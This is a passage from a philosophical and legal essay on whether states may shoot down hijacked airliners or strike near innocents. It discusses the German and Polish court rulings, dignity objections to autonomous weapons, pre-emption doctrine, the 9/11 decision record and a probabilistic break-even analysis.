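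The argument that the passengers are doomed anyway has convinced far more people. The judges answered that life and dignity have the same constitutional protection however long a person has left, and that people on the ground can rarely be sure the passengers are doomed. The second answer concerns uncertain evidence, which is a separate problem. If the passengers' deaths are certain, firing in the airliner case takes at most ten minutes from each of them, or 25 hours in total, while holding fire takes decades from many of the 1,000 people on the ground. Bertram thinks a theory is refuted if it forbids the shot in these circumstances.

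A defender of the Court can point to a doctor who kills a patient with ten minutes to live so that someone else can have the heart. This is murder, even though the patient would soon have died. The example shows that a short life keeps its protection, but not that this protection is unlimited. The cases also differ because the doctor needs the patient's body, while the air force does not need the passengers. The argument that the passengers will die anyway therefore can't justify the shooting by itself, but the Court's answer does not make the 25 hours irrelevant unless the passengers really are a means.

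The judges reacted most sharply to the suggestion that people aboard have become part of the weapon and must accept being treated as such. They called it "a blatant denial of the human quality" of the victims. The argument also seems unnecessary, since someone who favours firing can agree that the people aboard are not part of the weapon and still argue that it is permissible to destroy the plane being used as one.

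The judges declined to say whether the Basic Law sometimes requires citizens to sacrifice their lives for the community. They reasoned that such a duty, if it exists, applies to attacks meant to destroy the state and its legal order, whereas the Aviation Security Act also covered attacks by ordinary criminals and mentally unstable people. They thought that even politically motivated hijackers do not threaten the state's existence.

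If dignity has no exceptions, it is unclear why a threat to the state might create one when a threat to 1,000 people does not. The judges also confined their ruling to operations outside war, so it does not settle Ladiges's question of what happens in war. If the armed forces may not kill innocent people even then, they cannot defend the country effectively. If they may, dignity has less protection in war, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that is supposed to be inviolable.

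### The people on the ground

The remaining argument, and the most serious, is that the German state has a duty to protect life as well as a duty not to take it. The Court accepts that in special cases the state may have only one means of protection left and must then use it. People in the tower could argue that theirs is such a case. Otto Schily, who was interior minister when parliament passed the act, had defended the power to shoot on these grounds.

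The German Federal Constitutional Court replied that the state may protect people only by constitutional means, and that the passengers have a right to protection too. Lepsius is astonished at how briefly the judges dealt with the duty to protect, since he cannot imagine a better case for it. He is also pleased, because he thinks the doctrine of protective duties was a mistake. In his view, the Court denied parliament the right to "make tragic choices", so anyone who has to make one cannot use a statute to avoid responsibility.

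Critics answer that this puts people on the ground at risk. Opinio Juris' *Germany Disarms Itself Against September 11 Attacks*, a blog post from shortly after the ruling, calls the decision "almost indefensible" and warns that it invites someone to try the tactic. Ladiges agrees that it gives attackers a stronger motive to hijack planes with innocent people aboard, because the state cannot legally shoot those planes down. Neither offers evidence that hijackers consider constitutional law when they plan attacks. But even if the ruling changes nobody's plans, the people in the tower still have a complaint, because the state could save them and has decided not to.

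The people on the ground are as helpless as the passengers. The judges note elsewhere in the judgment that people in the target area usually cannot get out of the way, so helplessness cannot explain why the passengers' claim wins. It wins because the duty not to kill is ranked above the duty to save. The state would kill the passengers by shooting down the plane, but would only fail to save the people on the ground if it held fire. Many philosophers accept some ranking of this kind, but it needs its own defence. Appealing to dignity does not provide one for people who think that a state wrongs its citizens just as badly by abandoning them.

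### Whether the passengers are a means

The Court's dignity argument rests largely on the claim that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others". Taken literally, this claim is probably false, because on Quinn's distinction the air force would not be using them. A commenter on Bertram's post, who doubts that Kant would have required the ruling, says that the passengers are "beside the point".

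Ripstein's defence depends less on that phrase. He starts from Kant's idea that a state may use force only if all its citizens could together authorise it. Citizens could give themselves only laws that respect each person's independence, which they cannot trade for anything, including safety. They could not give themselves a law that ordered an innocent person to stand in the path of a bullet. Ripstein argues that such an order would be illegitimate even if the bullet threatened many people or the person was likely to die soon anyway. The state therefore cannot exempt itself from this ban when the person is a passenger on a hijacked plane. He says passengers cannot be "conscripted into the project" of the ministry any more than into that of the hijackers.

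Ripstein's argument goes wrong with the bullet example. A state that makes someone stand in front of a bullet uses that person's body to stop it, whereas a state that shoots down a plane does not use the passengers' bodies to stop anything. Ripstein needs a case in which the state kills an innocent person who is merely in the way, and whether citizens could authorise such a killing is the question he set out to answer. People who might be in the plane or in the tower could well prefer a state that fires. Ripstein would say that they are then bargaining away their independence for an advantage, but his critics can reply that people killed in the tower lose their independence too.

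Another reading of the judgment does not require the passengers to be useful. According to Lepsius, the Court objected to a law that counts people's deaths as unavoidable damage for the sake of other aims, and so turns persons into things. On this reading, parliament does the wrong when it passes a law allowing the state, in advance, to kill certain innocent people. This fits the judges' statement that the decisive issue was whether the legislature may authorise such killings, and their refusal to say whether criminal law should punish someone who fires without authority.

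Even this version can seem to forbid too much. A commenter at Opinio Juris objected that the same reasoning would forbid the police to shoot at a hostage-taker when the hostages might die, and would even forbid the state to build a road that is less than perfectly safe. A reasonable answer is that a road builder does not expect any particular person to die, while a missile kills practically everyone aboard the plane. But the ruling then depends partly on probabilities, which are hard to fit into an absolute principle. This version is still the most plausible reading, since it explains most of what the judges did without relying on the dubious claim about means.

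### Empty planes, attackers and falling wreckage

The Court did not object in principle to shooting at an unmanned aircraft, so the drones covered by Germany's 2026 law do not raise the dignity problem. It also allowed force against a plane that carries only attackers.

The German Federal Constitutional Court reasons that when the state holds attackers responsible for the consequences of what they have chosen to do, it treats them as people who can make choices rather than as objects. They can also prevent the shooting at any moment by giving up their plan. If the authorities mistake a harmless pilot flying alone for an attacker, the pilot can respond to a warning shot by turning away or landing, but the passengers of a hijacked airliner have no such option.

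Once the judges had removed the dignity problem, they applied the ordinary proportionality test. They found that saving lives was important enough to justify killing the attackers, that shooting might save lives in some cases, that no milder measure would be equally effective, and that the attackers had created the danger themselves. Section 14(3) still failed because the first ground applied to all of it. Ladiges points out that, oddly, the law as the Court then read it did not let the air force shoot down even a plane carrying only terrorists.

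The judges also reported advice from the hearing that nobody should fire if falling wreckage is certain to harm people in a densely populated area, and they left it to the minister to consider this in each case.

The child in the strike case is much like someone under the wreckage, close to the target but not inside it. The Court never discussed such a strike. But if the missile is certain to kill the child, the Court's reasoning seems to forbid a law that would let German forces launch it at home in peacetime, whatever the terrorists are planning. If the risk to the child is small, the passage on wreckage appears to leave room for judgement. The ruling does not settle the question for war. Beestermöller's theory, by contrast, permits this strike but forbids shooting down the airliner, so two absolute prohibitions that both rule out attacking the plane can lead to different conclusions about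 the child.

### Poland in 2008

Two and a half years later, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar power. The official case summary, *Wyrok z 30 września 2008 r., K 44/07* (2008), describes a provision that let the air defence command destroy a civil aircraft if state security required it and the command judged that the aircraft was being used unlawfully, particularly for a terrorist attack. The head of the Supreme Court had challenged the provision, and the five judges ruled without dissent.

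The Polish law was much looser than the German one. "Unlawful use" could include smuggling, and "state security" could mean protecting state secrets or infrastructure, so the law did not even limit the power to cases where lives were at stake. The Tribunal said this vagueness was enough to void the law but thought the questions about life and dignity were more important. It accepted that the state may sometimes take life, but only when absolutely necessary and only to save life. It called the second requirement a symmetry between what the state sacrifices and what it rescues.

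The Tribunal rejected shooting down an airliner to save people on the ground, even though this seems to pass the symmetry test. It reasoned that on most approaches to Polish airports, there would be no time to make a proper decision and carry it out. The threat to people on the ground is almost always hypothetical, while the missile means practically certain death for everyone aboard. The passengers are also the hijackers' victims, not aggressors, and firing would "reify" them, or turn them into things. Like the German judges, the Tribunal made an exception for planes that carry only attackers, and it dismissed the claims that passengers tacitly consent or are part of a weapon.

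The Polish Tribunal deals better than the German Court with the conflict between protecting the passengers and protecting people on the ground. It says openly that the state owes protection to both, and that failing to protect people on the ground does not release the state from the ban on deliberately killing innocent passengers. The German argument also needs to rank the ban on killing above the duty to protect, but it relies more on the idea that shooting down the plane uses the passengers as a means. The Tribunal adds that the passengers are in danger partly because the state has already failed to protect them. It also notes that under the Polish constitution even martial law cannot restrict the protection of life and dignity, so it leaves less room than the German Court for an exception in an emergency.

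However, the Tribunal's ruling did not cover another statute, on protecting the state border, which contained a power to destroy foreign civil aircraft. In October 2008, the Tribunal told parliament that it needed to deal with that power as well.

### Whether death by machine is a further insult

Both courts assumed that a human would give the order. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think that if a machine gives it, the victims suffer an additional violation of their dignity, even if the machine obeys the laws of war better than soldiers do.

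In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that people have a moral and legal duty not to hand lethal decisions to unsupervised machines. He thinks the laws of war presuppose human judgement because, unlike the rules of chess, they have to be interpreted. For example, the authorities may have to decide whether a civilian's actions harm one side in a conflict directly enough to make them a lawful target. Asaro wants a new principle that taking a human life always requires an informed and considered human judgement.

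Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argues that a person targeted by a robot is reduced to "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to the humanity of the other side. He thinks this also damages the dignity of the people in whose name the robot kills, because they lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points" and cannot understand the value of a life.

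The obvious reply is that a bomb does not understand the value of a life either. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they offend dignity in several ways, but concludes that they are not unique in this. Every lethal weapon violates dignity if war itself does, and chemical and nuclear weapons violate it if extreme suffering does. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that opponents have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons and no others have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity.

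Asaro and Heyns can answer that a person who understood what death means chose the bomb's target. This is convincing for a sniper, but less so for an artillery crew that shells a map square, or for a minister who never sees the plane and knows the passengers only as a number on a list. Their argument against machines also applies less clearly to a weapon that follows a rule, because people chose the rule and may have thought carefully about whom it would kill. The argument is strongest against a machine that judges for itself, since perhaps nobody has then considered the victims. It is weak against a machine that only advises, provided that the minister does more than accept the advice.

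Heyns's point about appealing to someone's humanity applies differently to the child and to the 150 passengers. A crew that sees the child on a video feed may decide to wait, while a machine whose rule accepts one civilian death will launch. But a machine with a limit of zero civilian deaths would not launch if it detected a child, whereas an angry or exhausted crew might. If what matters is the child's chance of survival, the choice between machine and crew depends on the particular machine and the particular crew. The 150 passengers have nobody to appeal to even if humans make every decision, and any mercy towards them would endanger the people on the ground.

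Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, would use the word "dignity" much more sparingly. According to Sharkey, he holds that dignity belongs to individuals, not to the human species, and consists of a few basic rights, including rights against severe humiliation and against being used merely as a means to other people's ends. He complains that campaigners use the term for the whole of morality or just to express revulsion. He thinks autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians who live in constant dread of them. But remote-controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread, so the harm to dignity depends on how an army uses a weapon, not on whether a person fires it.

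Another possible objection is that it is degrading to be killed by something of lower standing than oneself. Pop considers this in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post, drawing on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that modern societies give everyone the respect once reserved for nobles. Pop notes that opponents of autonomous weapons do not make this argument. It would be a weak one in the passengers' case, since they are unlikely to care about the standing of whatever shoots them down. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* raises the possibility that precise machines could spare victims the slow, agonising deaths that older weapons often cause, which might matter more to them.

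Heyns's argument about the people who send the machine is harder to dismiss by comparing the machine to a bomb. In an article for Lawfare, Saxton argues that the main threat to dignity comes from the changed relation between weapons and their operators, who may feel less responsible for the destruction. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that such weapons dehumanise those who kill as well as those who die. These are good reasons to worry about what happens to an air force that no longer has to think about the people it kills. But they have little bearing on the victims' dignity, since a passenger does not suffer an extra wrong merely because the minister has become callous.

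Campaigners have a tactical reason to keep returning to dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends it over the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because engineers might one day solve that problem. Sharkey prefers the argument from machines' limitations and thinks dignity is too ambiguous to justify a ban by itself. Her argument does get weaker as machines improve, but the dignity argument avoids this only by setting aside how many people live or die. Someone who learned that a machine would kill half as many children as a human would could reasonably object to setting that difference aside.

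### What the 2006 judgment implies for machines

Opponents of autonomous weapons and the German judges both object to treating people as objects, but their arguments are independent because each applies to a case that the other does not cover. The judgment therefore does not by itself support the argument against machines.

Suppose the minister personally considers the passengers, understands what their lives are worth, and orders the air force to fire. This satisfies Asaro's requirement of human judgement, but the Court still forbids a law that permits the order. Suppose instead that a machine shoots down a plane carrying only hijackers, after they ignore its warning. Asaro and Heyns would object. The Court's dignity reasoning gives no obvious ground for objecting, since the hijackers chose to attack and could have turned away. The judges assumed that a minister would decide, but they did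 not base their exception for attackers on that assumption.

The judgment creates a different problem for machines. A fighter pilot can shoot down an airliner without legal authority and face a court afterwards, and the judges deliberately left open how criminal law should treat this. But if an air force connects a machine to a missile battery, somebody has to approve beforehand either the rule the machine will apply or how much it may decide for itself. If that approval covers a plane with innocent passengers, the state has authorised killing them in advance, which the Court said no German law may do.

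## Acting before the attack on uncertain evidence

Besides their concern about dignity, the German judges doubted that a minister deciding whether to shoot down an airliner could know, with minutes left, what the people in the cockpit meant to do. The minister has to act before the hijackers have hurt anyone on the ground, so the order rests on a prediction, and nobody can undo it if the prediction is wrong. Most of the thinking about using force before an attack concerns wars between states, but much of it also applies to a single plane or missile.

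### Imminence, necessity and last resort

An attack is imminent when it is about to begin. Force against it is necessary when nothing less harmful would stop the attack, and a last resort when people have tried the milder options or have good reason to think those would fail. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan sorts uses of force by timing. Force against an attack in progress is defence, force against an imminent attack is pre-emption, and force against a more distant threat is prevention.

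Firing at the airliner would be pre-emption. The hijackers have already attacked the people aboard, but the attack on the target is still ten minutes away. The strike case is harder to classify, because terrorists who are "preparing an attack" might be loading a van or still looking for somewhere to rent.

The usual test for pre-emption comes from a dispute over an American steamship, the *Caroline*. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were using the ship to supply their camp on an island in the Niagara River. A party from the Canadian side crossed to the American bank by night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. In April 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, asked Britain to show that the need for self-defence had been overwhelming, leaving "no choice of means" and "no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders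 had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". *The Law of the Day* separates these phrases into tests of necessity, imminence and proportionality, and notes that earlier standards for defensive war were often broader and vaguer.

It is unclear whether the raid itself passed the test. According to *The Merits of the Case*, many scholars have thought it did, and the American authorities seem to have been unable to suppress the rebels. But *The Merits of the Case* also mentions that the Canadians could have waited for the ship's next trip into Canadian waters. If so, they had a choice of means and a moment to think.

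Taken literally, Webster's words would also rule out most decisions to fire at an airliner, because a minister with ten minutes has some time to deliberate. They fit a machine even worse, since it can compare the options in a second and so always has time to deliberate. The sensible reading is that the words require that no time remains to try anything else. Imminence then matters largely because it shows that force is a last resort.

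Webster's standard is too strict for states, according to Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He would allow a first strike in response to a "sufficient threat", which has three parts:

- a manifest intent to injure
- enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger
- a situation in which waiting, or doing anything except fighting, greatly increases the risk

Walzer does not think boasts, insults or ordinary arms races justify striking first. His main example of a justified first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In the preceding three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a UN force, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that it would aim to destroy Israel if war came. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists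 who could not stay mobilized for long, so Israel's position got worse as it waited. He concludes that Israel was entitled to strike first even though an Egyptian attack was probably not imminent.

If the minister has the facts right, the hijackers meet all three parts of the test. The doubt is whether they intend to crash the plane, since people have also hijacked planes to bargain or to escape. In the strike case, intelligence may make the terrorists' intent and preparations clear, but waiting might not increase the risk much if the police could arrest them tomorrow.

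### Probability in place of time

How soon an attack would come may matter mostly as a clue to how likely the harm is. McMahan points out that even an attack in progress does not make harm certain, because the attacker may be incompetent, repent or fall ill. A distant attack can be more certain than a near one. He imagines a patient who has about a week before complete paralysis begins to set in. An old enemy has promised to kill the patient then and has worked out the details in a diary. The police do not believe the patient, and only one hospital has the necessary life support. McMahan thinks it is permissible for the patient to kill the enemy now if there is no other way to survive.

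Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, takes this further and defines pre-emption by certainty instead of time. He compares a 5 per cent chance of an attack in three days with a 95 per cent chance of an attack in ten years, and stipulates that only an immediate strike would stop either one. He thinks force would be wrong against the near but unlikely attack and could be justified against the distant but likely one. This seems right, but it depends mostly on the stipulation. Ten years usually leave room for a treaty, a new government or better defences, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would support a 95 per cent forecast over such a period. Time therefore still matters somewhat in its own right, because people need it to try alternatives to force.

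Like Vergara, Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, treats imminence as a probability above some threshold, for example 80 per cent. He warns against reaching the threshold by adding up small risks. If an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 80 per cent after a little more than 15 years, but nobody would call that attack imminent. An annual risk of 10 per cent suggests that the enemy has no present intention of attacking, and that the risk comes mostly from accidents and possible changes of mind. Luban therefore wants the probability to rest on facts about the enemy's record, policy and intentions.

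His warning applies to a machine that advises on the strike. An officer who sees only a risk score of 80 per cent cannot tell whether it came from an intercepted order to attack on Friday or from many weak associations that make violence likely at some point.

Luban also opposes any general permission for preventive war, even among states that act in good faith, because leaders cannot measure distant threats precisely and tend to judge badly when the stakes are high. Such a permission would also turn rivals into threats, since each would have to fear that the other might strike first on a guess. He makes an exception for the likely victim of a state whose militarism, violent record and growing arsenal make an attack very probable.

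Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains why restraint usually makes everyone safer. When states generally do not strike first, each has less reason to fear a first strike and so less reason to launch one. This only works on opponents who would leave others alone if left alone themselves. Shue accepts that some terrorists will try to kill whatever anyone else does, so threatening to strike them first does not make them more dangerous. The same is probably true of hijackers who have decided to die. However, this exception covers only people the government has identified correctly, because killing the wrong people gives others a reason to fear and fight it. Shue adds that killing one terrorist may bring forward two more, in which case a strike saves fewer lives than it first appears to.

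### Why the standard of proof rises for innocent victims

According to Dipert (2006), the morality of both pre-emptive and preventive war turns on how much evidence there is for the threat and what kind. The amount of evidence needed should also depend on who will die. McMahan's account of liability suggests an argument for this:

1. People who wrongly make themselves look like a threat are partly responsible if others have to choose between their lives and someone else's.
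2. It is therefore fair that they bear more of the risk that the others are mistaken.
3. The passengers and the child have done nothing to create the threat or the appearance of one.
4. So only the harm that the shot prevents can justify killing them, and one has to discount that harm by the chance that it would never have happened.

McMahan's discussion of bluffing supports the first two premises. He holds that if someone threatens to kill another person without meaning it, and the person threatened reasonably responds with force, the bluffer is mainly responsible for the resulting danger. For much the same reason, the German Federal Constitutional Court let uncertainty about motives count against the people aboard a plane carrying only suspects.

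A high probability of future violence does not remove this protection. McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy whose rare combination of genes gives him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. It might be permissible to keep him away from other people for life, but McMahan thinks society would still wrong him by doing so, because he has done nothing yet, and would owe him compensation. It would not be permissible to kill him if locking him up would protect people well enough, even if killing him would protect them better. The passengers and the child in the blast zone have an even stronger claim to protection, since nobody expects them to hurt anyone.

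McMahan concludes that preventive war could be just in principle but rarely is in practice, because the evidence is almost never good enough and most of the people killed would be soldiers who may know nothing of their leaders' plans. He says the morality of prevention would look very different if an "intentionometer" could infallibly detect what people intended. But a machine that watches aircraft detects only speed, height, course and radio silence, and somebody has to infer the intention from those.

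### What people knew on 11 September 2001

The best record of how bad the evidence can be comes from the September 11 attacks, which led to the German law. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* reconstructs that morning from radar data, tapes and interviews. The air defence sector for the north-eastern United States had four fighters on alert. Its procedures assumed that a hijacked plane would be easy to find, that there would be time to ask several levels of command, and that the hijackers would not want to crash.

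The sector heard about the first hijacked plane, American 11, nine minutes before it hit the World Trade Center. That was the longest warning the sector got that day. The hijackers had turned off the transponder, which broadcasts a plane's identity and altitude, so the sector's staff had to search for a radar echo without that information, and they were still searching after the plane hit the tower.

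American 77 disappeared from a controller's screen in Indianapolis at 8:56. He knew nothing about the events in New York and assumed that the plane had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure and crashed. Radar was still tracking it, but for more than eight minutes the echo did not appear on the controllers' screens, partly because of the way their software processed radar data. By the time it reappeared, they had stopped looking or were looking in the wrong direction. The plane flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing.

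Meanwhile, at 9:21, a controller in Boston told the sector that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, although it had crashed more than half an hour earlier. The sector sent up fighters from Langley in Virginia to intercept it, but they flew out over the ocean by mistake. The sector learned only at 9:34, by chance, that American 77 was missing. When American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:38, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

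Air traffic managers then suspected Delta 1989, mainly because it was a Boeing 767 on a transcontinental flight from Boston, like the two planes that had hit the towers. Fighters took off from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it. Nobody had hijacked it, and it landed safely in Cleveland.

The orders to fire came after this, in response to United 93 and then to another aircraft:

| Time | What happened |
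|---|---|
| 9:28 | A controller in Cleveland and nearby pilots hear sounds of a struggle on the radio |
| 9:34 | Word of the hijacking reaches the headquarters of the civil aviation authority, which never asks the military for help |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back. The Pentagon's command centre hears of the hijacking at about the same time, from the White House |
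| 10:07 | The air defence sector hears of the hijacking from Cleveland, where the caller does not know that the plane has crashed |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney hears that the plane is 80 miles from Washington and authorises fighters to engage it |
| 10:15 | The sector learns that United 93 is down |
| About 10:30 | Cheney gives a further authorisation, against an aircraft five to ten miles away that turns out to be a medical helicopter |
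| 10:31 | The authorisation to shoot reaches the sector, which does not pass it to the pilots it controls |

The Secret Service had been following United 93 on a display that showed the plane's projected path instead of its actual radar echo. A few minutes after the first request, an aide told Cheney that the plane was now 60 miles away, and Cheney gave the authorisation again. A computer had calculated each updated position from old evidence, although the updates sounded like new evidence.

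The sector's officers did not pass on the order because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots from Langley still had instructions only to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. Nobody had told their leader about the hijackings, so when he saw the Pentagon burning he suspected a Russian cruise missile. At 10:39 Cheney told the defence secretary that he understood the pilots had already "taken a couple of aircraft out", but they had shot down nothing. Other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base at 10:42 under separate instructions that let the lead pilot decide whether to shoot.

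All of Cheney's authorisations that morning concerned aircraft that were no longer a threat or had never been one. Quicker communication might have saved lives in New York or at the Pentagon, but it would also have delivered the order to engage a helicopter that posed no threat. A machine using radar data might have detected that United 93 had disappeared, but one using the plane's projected path would have shown it steadily approaching.

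The investigators estimated that United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, and doubted the military's claim that it would have shot the plane down in time.

### How little an interceptor can see

The Frankfurt incident of January 2003 shows that even an explicit threat can mislead. An armed man had named his target, which would seem to be stronger evidence than the radio silence that starts most alerts. Although a police helicopter and two fighters were watching him, the authorities still took about half an hour to realise that he was confused and acting alone. A machine programmed to fire at any hijacked aircraft within range whose hijacker had named a target would have killed him and scattered wreckage over the banking district.

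Two professional associations told the German court that fighters would not remove this kind of doubt. The pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, said that information from interception is vague at best, even in perfect weather. A fighter can get only so close to a suspicious plane, visual contact is often difficult, and its crew can see little of what is happening on board. The hijackers' aims will usually remain a matter of speculation until the end. The association feared that a minister would therefore give the order too early.

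The cabin crew's association, UFO, said that information would have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, with possible mistakes at each step, and that the situation on board might change within seconds. It concluded that the minister would generally have to act on suspicion. Both associations had an interest in the case because they represented people whom the air force might have shot down. However, the record from 11 September supports their statements, and the court found nothing unrealistic in them.

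International lawyers have a similar standard for states. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* says that anticipatory self-defence requires virtual certainty that an attack will happen, and about its time, place and author. In the airliner case, the minister may have a fair idea of the time and can guess the place from the plane's course. But the associations thought nobody could establish whether there would be an attack.

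### The break-even probability

If the minister cannot be certain of an attack, the minister needs to know what probability would be enough to justify shooting. Let *p* be the probability that the people flying the plane mean to crash it into the target. Suppose that 20 per cent of such attacks fail or are stopped without any deaths, that a successful attack kills the 150 people aboard and 1,000 on the ground, and that if the plane is shot down, its wreckage kills 10.

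Shooting then kills 160 innocent people, whatever the hijackers intended. Waiting kills nobody if the plane is harmless. If it is not, waiting kills 1,150 people with a probability of 0.8, so the expected number of deaths from waiting is

0.8 × 1,150 × *p* = 920*p*.

Someone who only counts lives should shoot if 920*p* is greater than 160, or *p* is above about 0.17. On this view, the minister should kill 150 passengers even if the plane is probably harmless.

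A constraint against killing raises the required probability. If a shot must prevent more than *k* deaths for each death it causes, 920*p* must exceed 160*k*. With a *k* of 5, *p* must be above 0.87. If *k* is 5.75 or higher, even certainty does not justify the shot. The constraint therefore works as a standard of proof, and even a moderate constraint requires near-certainty.

These figures count the passengers both among those the hijackers would kill and among those the air force would kill. One objection is that the air force cannot claim to save people it shoots down. If only people on the ground count as saved, the expected number saved is 800*p*, and a *k* of 5 is never exceeded, even when *p* is 1. Another is that the air force is answerable only for passengers who would otherwise have lived, which lowers the required probability to 0.57 for a *k* of 5. How much proof the minister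 needs therefore depends heavily on whether the passengers are treated as doomed anyway.

The number of innocent people aboard has an even larger effect. If the same plane carried only the person flying it and the other figures stayed the same, then with a *k* of 5 the minister could fire once *p* was above about 0.07. The threshold would not be closer to zero mostly because the wreckage could kill people on the ground.

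### What a warning sign proves

The minister also needs an estimate of *p*, and a reliable warning sign can make it look much higher than it is. Suppose that 1 alert in 200 is a real attack, and that a sign such as a sudden turn towards a city after the radio goes silent appears in 95 per cent of attacks and 2 per cent of harmless cases. A plane showing this sign has only about a 19 per cent chance of being a renegade, because harmless alerts are so much more common than attacks.

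Out of 20,000 alerts, 100 would be attacks, and 95 of those would show the sign. The other 19,900 would be harmless, but 398 of them would show it too. So 493 planes show the sign and only 95 of them are attacking. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once one has seen the evidence, does the same sum in one line:

*p* = (0.005 × 0.95) / (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.19.

This is just above 0.17, so counting lives favours shooting, although four in five of these planes are false positives. If an air force shot down all 493, it would kill about 64,000 people in or under harmless planes. Shooting down the real attackers would save about 72,000 more people than it killed. The policy would therefore save a net total of about 8,500 lives, but most of the people it killed would never have been in danger from anyone else. With a *k* of 5, the sign does not come close to justifying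 a shot.

Even for someone who only counts lives, a small change in the assumptions reverses the decision. If fewer than about 1 alert in 227 is a real attack, *p* drops below 0.17 and the air force should hold fire. Nobody knows the true rate that precisely. German fighters take off once or twice a month to check on silent planes, so a rate of 1 in 200 would imply a real attack every 8 to 17 years, which is probably too pessimistic for normal times. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, *p* is only 0.02 for the same sign. On a morning when planes have already hit two towers, the rate is far higher, but false reports are also more common, as Delta 1989 and the phantom American 11 show.

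It is also hard to know how often the sign appears in real attacks, because there have been so few. On 11 September the hijackers switched off the transponder on three of the four planes. That is some evidence that attackers do this, but four planes are too few to show whether it happens in 60 per cent of attacks or 95 per cent. A machine can apply Bayes' rule faster and more reliably than a frightened minister, but it would have to rely on the same limited data.

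Combining signs helps only if they are independent. A second independent sign of the same quality would raise *p* from 0.19 to 0.92, high enough even for a *k* of 5. But radio silence and a dead transponder can both result from one electrical failure, which is how the controller in Indianapolis explained the loss of American 77. A machine that treated them as independent would greatly overestimate *p*.

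The model assumes that a missile never misses and that every attack kills the same number of people. It ignores any benefit from deterring future hijackers and any harm from making passengers afraid of their own air defence. It also assumes that everyone survives a failed attack, whereas everyone aboard United 93 died. Correcting this last assumption leaves the break-even probability at about 0.17. The number of people at the target matters much more. If half of them have left the building, waiting leads to 520*p* expected deaths and the break-even probability rises to 0.31.

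### The value of waiting

So far the minister has had to choose between firing now and not firing at all. With ten minutes left, the minister can usually also wait briefly and then decide. The minister can reverse a decision to hold fire as long as the shot remains possible, but cannot undo killing the passengers.

Suppose that *p* is 0.19 and that within three minutes a fighter pilot can make a further check, independent of the first sign and just as reliable. If the check confirms the suspicion, the minister fires. If it does not, *p* drops to about 0.01 and the minister holds fire. The expected numbers of deaths are:

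| Decision | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Fire now | 160 |
| Never fire | 177 |
| Wait for the check, then decide | 41 |

Waiting is by far the best choice, because it avoids nearly all the false positives and still stops nearly all the attacks. The associations' evidence suggests that no pilot could make a check this accurate. But even a poor check, which is positive in 60 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of harmless cases, reduces the expected number of deaths to about 115. Waiting for the poor check is better than firing at once unless the probability of losing the chance to shoot is above about 72 per cent.

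A check is worth waiting for only if the result could change the decision. If *p* were already 0.9, a negative result from the good check would bring it down to 0.31. Someone who only counts lives would still fire, so waiting would be pointless. Someone with a *k* of 5, who needs *p* to be at least 0.87, would not fire after a negative result. People who take the constraint against killing more seriously therefore have more reason to wait.

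The facts can also change during the wait. The passengers may retake the cockpit, the hijackers may start to negotiate, and people may leave the target, as they did in Frankfurt. But a plane that was over farmland may reach the suburbs, where its wreckage would kill more people. The latest moment to decide depends on these possible changes and on how long the order takes to arrive. On 11 September Cheney's authorisation took at least 16 minutes to reach the air defence sector, and a minister who had to allow for such a delay could not wait at all in the airliner case. If a machine only carried out the order, its speed would give the minister more time to learn that the order was a mistake, although people usually fear that a machine's speed will make it fire too soon.

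In the strike case, waiting also gives the child a chance to leave. Suppose the terrorists' attack would kill 20 people and the child has an 80 per cent chance of going home within the hour. On average, an hour's delay saves 0.8 of a life but loses 20 lives multiplied by the added risk that the terrorists slip away and carry out the attack. Someone who only counts lives should wait if that added risk is below 4 per cent. With a *k* of 5, the limit rises to 20 per cent.

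Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. According to McMahan, the attack could not wait until the reactor was running, because bombing it then would have released a catastrophic amount of radioactive material. But Israel still had time to choose the day, and it chose a Sunday, when it could expect the French engineers building the plant to be away.

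## Authorising the killing in advance, or breaking the law and answering for it

A minister who has good evidence and no time left to wait still needs to know whether the law allows the order to shoot. A state can settle this in three ways. Under prior authorisation, the law sets out in advance who may give the order and when. Under strict obedience, the law forbids the order and officials comply, even if 1,000 people die as a result. Under official disobedience, the law also forbids the order, but an official who is convinced it is right may break the law and must then face judgment.

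### For and against a statute

Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt* reports how two German members of parliament, Binninger and Hofmann, reacted when the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power to shoot in 2006. Binninger said that people might now have to watch a plane fly into a building. Hofmann still thought a statute was necessary. He did not want to rely on the general right to defend others, because that would leave the responsibility with the fighter pilot.

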